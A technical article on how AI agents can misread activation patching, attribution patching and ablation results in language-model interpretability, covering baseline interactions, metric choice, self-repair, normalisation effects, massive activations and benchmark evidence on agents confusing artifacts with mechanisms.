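To calculate the interaction, an agent needs four runs. Write Y(o, c) for the score when the component has its original activation and the rest of the model is reading the counterfactual prompt, and so on for the other combinations. Then

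interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c) − Y(c, o) + Y(c, c)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR circuit and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND circuit. A negative interaction means the component has less effect when the rest of the model runs on the original prompt, and a positive one means it has more.

Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers process that information together with the component's output. If the later layers only added the two, the interaction would be zero. In general, the size of the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much changing the prompt changes the component's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how strongly the later layers curve between the two prompts' activations. Halving both changes cuts this limit to at most a quarter, so noising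 and denoising should give more similar results when the counterfactual prompt is close to the original.

In these experiments, the two methods agreed less when the counterfactual prompt differed more from the original. Each method ranked all the attention heads in a model, and the rankings were then compared, with a correlation of 1 meaning they were identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, and 0.919 for IOI when the counterfactual swaps the names. It dropped to 0.509 when the counterfactual used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the same comparison gave 0.15, so the two methods hardly agreed on which heads matter.

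The figures for individual heads show how this would affect an agent's report. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual, and measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Effects are in logit difference, with ranks in parentheses. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
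|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | 1.236 |

An agent that used only noising would report that L9H6 harms the task, although it ranks second among the helpful heads under denoising. An agent that used only denoising would miss L8H6, which ranks first under noising. L5H5 has almost no effect under denoising because the counterfactual contains no repeated name, and restoring one head's signal about a repetition does little when the rest of the model is processing a sentence without one.

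The denoising effect also varied from prompt to prompt, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads this variation was larger than the size of the average effect. With 1,000 pairs, the average for the backup head L10H2 was 0.126, give or take 0.031. A person supplies 20 prompts to the agent that Haklay and colleagues tested. With 20 prompts, the margin would be about seven times as wide, or 0.22, so that agent could not have told whether the head helped or hurt.

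Components that an agent patches at the same time can also interact. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, and removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit has been removed, they push towards the wrong name, and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. A report that these heads "support the task" would therefore be true only when the circuit is intact. A similar interaction may explain why Zhang and Nanda got higher peaks from restoring several MLP layers together than from adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. For five layers, the joint peak was 1.75 times as high.

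Tests on artificial models can easily miss interactions. Researchers often test circuit-finding tools on small transformers compiled from programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers, and in 99 the interaction was effectively zero for every component and input pair they tried. Good results on such models are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle the disagreements between patching results that it will meet in a trained model.

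### Patching one direction

Patching along a single direction, as distributed alignment search does, complicates the choice of baseline, because it combines part of one run's activation with the rest of another's. The result may not match either run, as in the three-unit toy network, where the patch activated a normally idle unit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same effect in GPT-2 small, with a direction in an MLP layer that appears to encode the position of a name in IOI sentences, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The paper calls this an illusion, a description that Wu and others dispute in a published reply. The original paper also gives an equivalent reading, in which the layer contains two directions that both carry the information but whose effects normally cancel, and the patch reveals one by disturbing the balance. It finds this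 implausible as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. On either reading, an agent can't conclude from a successful patch along one direction that the layer as a whole normally changes the answer, and patching the whole layer is an obvious next test. The paper considers patches to directions in the residual stream less prone to the problem, and it found one there that further experiments supported.

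### The score can change the ranking

Two agents can use the same patch, prompts and direction and still rank components differently because they measure the output differently. Suppose the only possible next words are "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits of 3, 0 and 2. Component A raises the logits of both names by 2, and component B lowers the logit of "John" by 2.

| Removed | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Most likely word |
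|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 71% | Mary |
| A | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 27% | the |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 58% | Mary |

Only B matters when the effect is measured by logit difference, and only A matters when it is measured by accuracy. Both matter when it is measured by probability, but A matters more than three times as much as B. The right measure depends on the claim. A leads the model to predict that a name comes next, and B helps it choose between the names, so an agent studying the choice should use the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer this measure, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

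Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer, such as the two negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. In one of Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments, the original answer had an average probability of only 3% in the counterfactual run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of 2.7 points. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points and went undetected, although they did detect it using the logit difference. When the counterfactual used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.05%, and neither head could be detected from the change in probability, but both could still be detected using the logit difference.

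Accuracy is an even coarser metric. It changes only when a patch moves the correct answer above the highest-ranked wrong one, so the whole change can be attributed to one component when many contributed. Accuracy is better for checking a finished circuit than for finding its parts.

The logit difference also has a flaw, which matters particularly in denoising. Suppose it is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the counterfactual, so 0% recovery means −4 and 100% means 4. A patch that damages the model until it has no preference between the names gives a logit difference of 0, which the agent would record as 50% recovery even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell. This at least exposes cases where all of the recovery comes from a drop in the wrong answer's score.

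### When the agent only estimates the patch

Exact patching requires a separate run for every component, or 1,024 runs per prompt for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers therefore often screen components with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. If g is the gradient and δ is the new activation minus the old one, the estimated effect is g · δ. This estimate is exact when the score changes linearly with the activation. If the score is x² and x goes from 1 to 3, the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 9 − 1 = 8.

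Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this error to curvature in the rest of the network. An earlier idea was to correct for the curvature of the patched component itself, such as a single neuron. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

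Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. In the x² example H is 2, so the term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the total is exactly 8. The method needs only the product Hδ, which it can compute with one extra backward pass through the network, without computing all of H. The corrected estimate can still overshoot when δ is large, so a second version divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. The upper bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

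The tests covered 14 combinations of model and task, and treated the effects measured by exact patching as the true effects. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
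| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction clearly works on some tasks, but on Pythia-410M the one-step version more than doubled the error for IOI. On factual recall, even five steps left errors between 32% and 64% across the five models tested. The paper's headline claim that one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90% matches its figures for the median error across all heads, but for the five most important components, which an agent is most likely to write about, only one of the 14 combinations improved that much.

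Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the x² example the score is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but about two-thirds of the warnings were false alarms. An agent can therefore reasonably use the score to decide which components to patch exactly, but the score is a poor reason to discard a component.

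On IOI, exact patching ranked head L4H11 in GPT-2 small 7th among the 144 heads, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. An agent that kept only the top 26 heads, the number in the published circuit, would have dropped it. The head's warning score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

### Errors and answers to different questions

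Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figures include the same head, which ranked 7th under noising and 62nd under denoising with their prompts. Both ranks can be right, because noising and denoising measure different quantities. The gap between 7th and 27th is an error, because attribution patching tries to estimate the exact effect and is wrong when the two disagree.

When baselines give different results, the difference is informative if each result is accurate and the intervention has left the rest of the model working normally. If zero ablation has a large effect and a matched counterfactual has a small one, the component probably contributes something the model needs on both prompts. If denoising has a larger effect than noising, the rest of the model may already do what the component does, or may compensate when the component is disrupted (self-repair). If noising has the larger effect, the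 component probably depends on others that are active only on the original prompt. None of these conclusions follow if the gap comes from using too few prompts or from noise that scrambled the heads reading the signal.

Even a reliable gap doesn't identify the cause. Four backup heads in the IOI circuit behave like name movers and have negative interactions, so an agent might infer that they take over when the name movers fail. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, three of the four had about the same effect as before. The effect of L10H2, a backup head with a smaller interaction than any of those four, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

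Changing the baseline does not always change the conclusion. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Within each of the six pairs of its first four MLP layers, the interaction had the same sign whether the baseline was the mean or a matched prompt whose first year ended in 01, though the sizes differed somewhat. With the mean, removing the second and third layers together reduced performance by 1.107, while their separate effects summed to 0.891, so each matters more when the other is missing. That conclusion holds for both baselines, so an agent could report it without limiting it to one of them.

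## What does an ablation disturb besides the part removed?

In an ablation, an agent removes a component to see what the model can no longer do. The later layers still compute with whatever is left, and they may compensate for the loss, amplify what remains, or stop working properly on any task. The measured change therefore combines these reactions with the loss of the component's own contribution.

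### Direct and total effects

A component writes to the residual stream, which affects the score directly, through the output matrix, and indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLPs compute. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the score when every other component keeps its output from the normal run. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream.

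Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when an agent ablates the head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

A component can be important even if its direct effect is small. Only components at the last token position can affect the answer directly, because an attention head must carry anything computed earlier in the sentence to that position. A head that detects a repeated name mid-sentence therefore has no direct effect, even if the answer depends heavily on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in the early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, where ablation had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

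If a component both promotes the answer and supplies input to later components, removing it should reduce support for the answer by more than the component's direct contribution. Surprisingly, when the two were compared across the whole network, the reduction was smaller than the direct contribution for most prompts and layers.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported the first known case, in the IOI circuit. To check that they had found every name mover, Wang's team ablated all the known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight other heads now affected the output directly, and the team named them backup name movers. Four already resembled name movers in the normal run. The other four varied, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

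An agent that had run only this ablation would have called the name movers irrelevant, although they promote the right name more strongly than any other heads in the normal run.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in factual recall, using 1,209 prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

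Wang's team had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads instead of whole layers, using a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components restored far less than the head had contributed, and on others they restored more, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. An agent therefore can't correct its results by assuming that self-repair hides 70% of every effect.

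In later work on GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the name movers left the effects of some backup heads unchanged but reversed the effects of other heads. L11H2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after the removal. L10H7, one of the negative name movers, went from lowering it by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27. These figures come from patching with single counterfactual prompts, so they are not a repeat of the original experiment. An agent that studied either head only after the removal would wrongly conclude that the head raises the logit difference in the intact model.

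### A replacement or a released brake

Compensation doesn't always mean that one component takes over another's job. A later component may normally work against the head, and simply stop doing so when the head is gone. Here are the two cases with invented numbers, in which the head always adds 1 to the answer's score:

| | Later component, normal run | Score, normal run | Later component, head ablated | Score, head ablated |
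|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Brake | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −0.3 in both rows. If the later component is a backup, the direct effect is the better guide to what the head does in a normal run, because the full 1 point the head adds reaches the output. If the later component is a brake, the direct effect overstates the head's contribution, because the brake cancels most of what the head writes even in a normal run. To tell the cases apart, an agent has to look at the later component both before and after the ablation.

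Real models show both kinds of compensation. In the Chinchilla model, attention layers compensated more after early ablations, while at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that stopped suppressing the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small when the name movers are ablated, and that the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

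A few neurons often account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. An agent that identifies "the backup neuron" from one prompt will therefore probably be wrong about the next prompt.

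*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for some of this in newer models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in a layer's output almost completely and reinforced others. This happens on ordinary text, so the correction seems to be always active. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction instead, most clearly early in the network. They warn that this removal puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself, and that the response may have a separate cause. GPT-2 lacks the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the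 original backup heads.

For those cases, Rushing and Nanda speculate that an early component may signal that a task needs doing, and that the first head able to do it also cancels the signal. Ablating that head would then leave the signal in place for a later head to act on. This would fit their observation that backup name movers sometimes move names on general text with nothing ablated. If so, "backup" would describe a head's behavior in one experiment rather than its function. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to get repaired when ablated, so the idea can't apply to every head.

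### What normalisation does to the rest

An ablation can raise the right answer's score even when no later head or MLP changes its output, because the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its length (ignoring a constant √d, which doesn't matter here). Suppose a head writes (3, 6), the rest of the model writes (3, 2), and the first coordinate favours the right answer. With the head, the residual stream is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the first coordinate is 0.6 after normalisation. Setting the head's output to zero leaves (3, 2), and the normalised first coordinate rises to about 0.83, although the head's own contribution to that coordinate was positive.

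| | Residual stream | Divided by | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.60 |
| Head ablated | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| Head ablated, scale held fixed | (3, 2) | 10 | 0.30 |

The head supplied half of the answer's score before normalisation, yet the score rises when it goes. The reason is the 6 in its second coordinate, which made the residual stream much longer and so shrank everything in it. If S is the length before the ablation and S′ the length after it, then

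new score = (S / S′) × (old score + direct effect) = (10 / 3.61) × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.83

An agent that saw only the first two rows would report that the head works against the correct answer. Holding the scale fixed isolates the head's own effect on the answer.

Rushing and Nanda measured this rescaling on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, for the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, in 99% when they used its average output, and in every case when they used zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been promoting that word. Only the final normalisation comes after these heads, so no other component could have caused the increase.

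Even slight rescaling can hide the head's effect, because it applies to the whole logit and the head contributes only a small part of it. If the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.3 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit after ablation is 1.02 × 14.7 = 14.99, so the head appears to contribute almost nothing. The logit difference is less sensitive. If it starts at 3.5 and the head again contributes 0.3, it falls to 1.02 × 3.2 = 3.26, a drop of 0.24.

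Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, though they describe this in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and most self-repair must come from elsewhere. Still, they had at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, and a good part of it turned out to be a by-product of normalisation.

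### Parts that every task needs

Self-repair makes important components look unimportant. The opposite mistake is to ablate a component that the whole model depends on, test only one behaviour, and conclude that the component is specific to that behaviour.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme example. A few entries in the residual stream are vastly larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median. These entries sit in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely change from one text to another. Setting just four of them to zero, at the layer where they first appear, cut the model's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy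 at 68.94%. The model depends on these entries being present, but they carry almost no information about the prompt.

Part of the reason is that heads in later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold the massive entries, and the values from those tokens act as a constant added to each head's output. Zeroing the entries therefore disturbs heads throughout the network, whatever their function.

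One of the five tests consists of yes-or-no questions. An agent that ran only that test would very likely have seen the model fail and might have claimed to have found the part responsible for yes-or-no reasoning. A matched random control would have seemed to support that claim, because Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of entries of ordinary size and saw no drop in performance. Such a control shows that the chosen entries matter more than most, but the agent has to test unrelated tasks to learn whether they matter specifically to one behaviour.

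Not every model is so fragile. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wide range of models and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. These are some of their results on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Unmodified | Massive entries set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
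| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The researchers found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, so an agent can't assume that an ablation that was safe in one model will be safe in another.

An agent is unlikely to ablate just those four entries by accident, but it may well ablate the component that creates them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single MLP layer, which produces them when one particular entry of its input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). That entry's position is fixed for each model. Zero-ablating that layer in a model like Mistral-7B would therefore probably ruin whatever behaviour the agent was studying.

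A component can be general-purpose without involving massive entries. Wang's team found that GPT-2 small could still do the name task after they ablated any one MLP layer except the first. An agent that adds the first MLP to the circuit for names on this evidence may be wrong, because the result would be the same if that layer prepared every token, name or not, for the rest of the network. More generally, ablation removes everything a component carries, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In their Colosseum example, an agent looking for heads that register the landmark could just as easily pick one that registers the language.

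### What an ablation can still establish

None of this makes the measured total effect wrong. It remains sound evidence for an effect claim. With the direct effect and a few unrelated tasks alongside it, an agent can say rather more:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Unrelated tasks | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Unharmed | The component promotes the answer, and the model depends on it here |
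| Large | Small | Unharmed | The component promotes the answer, but later parts compensate or normally cancel it |
| Small | Large | Unharmed | The component works through later ones |
| Any | Large | Harmed | The damage is general, so the result says little about this behaviour |

A head whose output matters in every context belongs in the last row, even if it also does something specific to the task. Ablation alone can't separate the head's general contribution from its task-specific one.

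At best, such results support the claim that the model uses the head. Calling it a "landmark head" also requires evidence about what it responds to and what it writes.

Partial repair is often tolerable when the goal is to find the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and these stand out even when repair hides much of their effect. McGrath and colleagues, who had set out to automate ablation, reach a similar view but warn against ranking components by total effect alone. For example, if head A contributes 1 but later layers restore 70% of that after ablation, its measured effect is only 0.3. Head B, which contributes 0.5 and has no backup, then ranks above A.

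An agent can limit the side effects by holding the normalisation scale fixed or by avoiding zero as the replacement value. It can also use path patching, which changes what a component sends to one chosen destination and leaves its other connections unchanged. Wang's team first identified the name movers this way. They changed only what each head sent to the output without passing through other heads, so the backup heads' inputs stayed the same.

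Redundant parts show up when an agent ablates components in groups. Wang's team removed the same heads from the whole model and from their circuit running by itself. If the circuit contained everything relevant, performance should have dropped equally in both. A simpler circuit without the backup heads quickly failed this test, because its performance dropped much more than the whole model's. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type. But when they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87% of its normal value. Even this carefully studied circuit was missing something.

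## How often do agents report artifacts as mechanism?

Nobody appears to have directly measured what share of artifacts agents report as mechanisms. To do so, researchers would need a set of known artifacts, an agent that examines them, and a record of its verdict on each one. The closest evaluations all lack at least one of these, so their figures are only indirect evidence.

It is easy to confuse this rate with the share of an agent's mechanism claims that are really artifacts, which also depends on how common artifacts are. Here is an invented agent that reports half of all artifacts, and 90% of genuine mechanisms, as mechanisms:

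| 100 effects | Artifacts it reports as mechanisms | Genuine mechanisms it reports | Share of its claims that are artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artifacts, 80 genuine | 10 | 72 | 12% |
| 60 artifacts, 40 genuine | 30 | 36 | 45% |

The agent's judgement is the same in both rows, but its reports are much less reliable when artifacts are common. To decide whether to believe a report, a reader therefore also needs to know how often that kind of experiment produces artifacts, and this is uncertain too. Liu and Chen, for example, found far more suspect successes in one test on Qwen2.5-7B than in GPT-2 or Pythia.

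### Small circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their agent HyVE on their benchmark AgenticInterpBench, which has 84 small transformers. Each was built to carry out a short program, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Every step of the program has an assigned place in the transformer, so the researchers could label what each of 163 components does. HyVE gets a list of the components and five examples of inputs and outputs, and has to describe each component's job and choose one of five tags for it, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property of a single token or "aggregator" for one that summarises several positions.

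The researchers ran HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two grades counted. For 17 of the components, two people also rated how well the agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Average description grade (0 to 1) | Code runs without errors | Average plan rating (0 to 2) |
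|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.71 |

The tag accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because an agent could get 64% of the tags right without running a single experiment. In this benchmark, every attention head is either an aggregator or a "router", and the other three tags apply only to MLPs. An agent that called every head an aggregator and every MLP a "mapper", the most common MLP tag, would be right for 104 of the 163 components. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best average on them was only 0.59.

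These figures don't measure how often agents mistake artifacts for mechanism, because every component on the list has a real function. An agent can misidentify that function, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it would assign a function to a component that has none. Many of the errors also didn't come from misreading an experiment. GPT-5.4's code failed in almost half of its runs, which often left it with no result to interpret.

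A correct description also doesn't show that the agent interpreted its interventions correctly. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, where HyVE runs its causal tests, the average description grade fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model. The agents could evidently work out most of what they got right from observations and the examples. All four models now have successors, which may write better code and descriptions, but the benchmark still couldn't show how they handle artifacts.

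HyVE requires its agent to plan an intervention for every component. To test an agent without this requirement, Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running on the same Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code intervened on the model it was studying in only 15 of the 31 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified what the whole circuit does as often as HyVE did, 76.7% of the time, but its descriptions of individual components were worse.

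The 15 of 31 counts the cases with an intervention, whether or not Claude Code misread it. An artifact rate would not apply to the other 16, because Claude Code had no intervention to misread. Yet any mechanism it reported in those cases had less support than an artifact would have given it. An unsupervised agent could therefore score well on a measure of artifacts simply because it runs fewer experiments.

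### Tests that leave a rival explanation open

The plan ratings are more relevant to artifacts than the tags are. A plan gets 2 points if its result would support or refute the hypothesis, 1 if the experiment is relevant but indirect or incomplete, and 0 if it does not test the hypothesis.

In the transformer that tracks the fraction of "x" tokens, HyVE proposed that the first MLP detects whether a token is "x". It patched the MLP's output from an "x" into a run on another letter, and did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, both close to a complete switch. This is good evidence because HyVE's hypothesis predicts both results and few rival hypotheses do.

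A head in the next layer averages this signal over the tokens so far. One plan for testing the head was to replace its output with the mean output and measure how the resulting change varied with the running fraction. That would show that the head matters, but not how it works. The head attends evenly to all earlier tokens, but one of HyVE's descriptions said it prefers the "x" tokens. The ablation could have given the same result in either case, so an agent that relied on it would be reporting the head's role with evidence only that the model uses the head.

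The average scores give a range for how often this kind of gap occurred. Each of the 17 plans was worth up to 2 points, for a maximum of 34. GPT-5.4 lost 5 points in total, so between 3 and 5 of its plans scored below 2. Gemini lost 10 points (5 to 10 plans), Claude lost 13 (7 to 13 plans), and Qwen lost 22 (at least 11 plans).

An incomplete plan makes a mistake possible, but the agent may still reach the right answer. The plan ratings are also not very reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two raters scored only 0.37 for the plans, compared with 0.83 for the descriptions. Because the lower of their two ratings counted, any disagreement lowered the average. However, HyVE instructs its agent to reject a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous, which should make it more cautious than an agent without such a rule.

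### Four decoys in Llama-3-8B

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a small case study in the same paper. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, and asked it what each one does when the model adds three numbers. Six matter to the sum, two of them only as backups. The other four are decoys, which seem to promote the right answer under the logit lens, but the model doesn't need them to produce it.

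The MLP in the last layer is the component easiest to mistake for the mechanism. Its output raised the logit of the correct answer by an average of 15.7, but it also raised the logits of the individual numbers and the partial sums by 14.5 to 15.1, so it did little to single out the answer. Zeroing its output lowered accuracy on 99 prompts from 100% to 99%, while zeroing the head that carries the first number to the end of the prompt lowered it to 19%.

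Three people rated each description, and the majority verdict was used. The last column is calculated from the totals because the paper does not include verdicts for individual components.

| Model running HyVE | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Decoys described wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 or 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 to 4 of 4 |

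Gemini made seven errors and only six components are genuine, so it must have misjudged at least one decoy. At least three of its errors must involve genuine components. According to Khan and colleagues, it often treated positional or logit-lens signals as causal. That resembles mistaking an artifact for a mechanism, but the logit lens reads activations without changing them. Gemini's errors therefore show that it claimed too much from observation. They don't measure how often it would misread a steering, patching or ablation result.

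Ten components is also a very small sample. If they had been chosen at random, the 95% interval for Gemini's error rate would be about 40% to 89%, and Claude's perfect record would be compatible with an error rate of up to 28%. But the researchers picked the components deliberately and made four of them traps, so even these wide intervals are weak evidence about other circuits. All three models now have successors.

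The set-up may also have misled the agents. HyVE's standard prompt says that the listed components "have been identified as causally relevant to the task". If the researchers used the same prompt here, it gave the agents false information about the decoys, and an agent that believed it would have been following its instructions. The reference answer may also be too strict for another decoy, the MLP in layer 29, which raised the correct answer's logit by 8.4 and left the partial sums almost unchanged. The main evidence that this MLP is redundant is that accuracy held up when it was removed, but self-repair could also explain that, so an agent that called it a contributor might be partly right.

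In the case study, an agent also handled a misleading result well. HyVE, running on Claude, first guessed that head 1 in layer 16 was a main carrier of the third number. Ablating the head had no effect on accuracy, so the agent rejected the idea. It then proposed that the head was a backup, ablated it together with two stronger heads that carry the same number, and saw a large further drop in accuracy. The researchers found the same pattern in their own tests, where zeroing this head reduced accuracy from 41% to 12% when the two stronger heads were already suppressed.

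Plan ratings on the small circuits did not predict success on Llama. Gemini's plans had scored higher than Claude's, but on Llama Gemini got seven descriptions wrong and Claude got none wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about applying any of the benchmark's figures to larger models.

### Conclusions that the results do not support

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined finished research instead of single components. They collected 30 outputs, of which 20 came from AI agents and ten were code repositories by human researchers. The agents had tried to replicate known results in half of their outputs and explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, in the other half. MechEvalAgent, an evaluation system built on Claude Code, read each report, reran the code and filled in a checklist. It did this three times per output, and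 a checklist item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

| Checklist item | Outputs that failed |
|---|---|
| Key choices and conclusions have an explicit justification | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3.3% (1 of 30) |
| Effects are clearly larger than the baseline or its variation | 6.7% (2 of 30) |
| Tests confirm the proposed function of every component | 10% of the agents' outputs |
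| Key results come with a measure of uncertainty | 80% (24 of 30) |

The 23.3% failure rate includes the human-written outputs, and an output could fail the item for an unexplained threshold as well as for an unsupported conclusion. The figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as a rate of overclaiming. With 30 outputs, the 95% interval is about 12% to 41%. The "any of three runs" rule also raises failure rates.

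The item about component functions, which applied only to the agents' work, comes closer to assessing mechanism claims. But it covers whether the tests agreed with the proposed function, not whether something else could have produced the same result. None of the five items covers whether an effect is an artifact, so an agent could run an ablation correctly, get a large and repeatable effect, name the wrong mechanism and still pass all five. The true artifact rate could therefore be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

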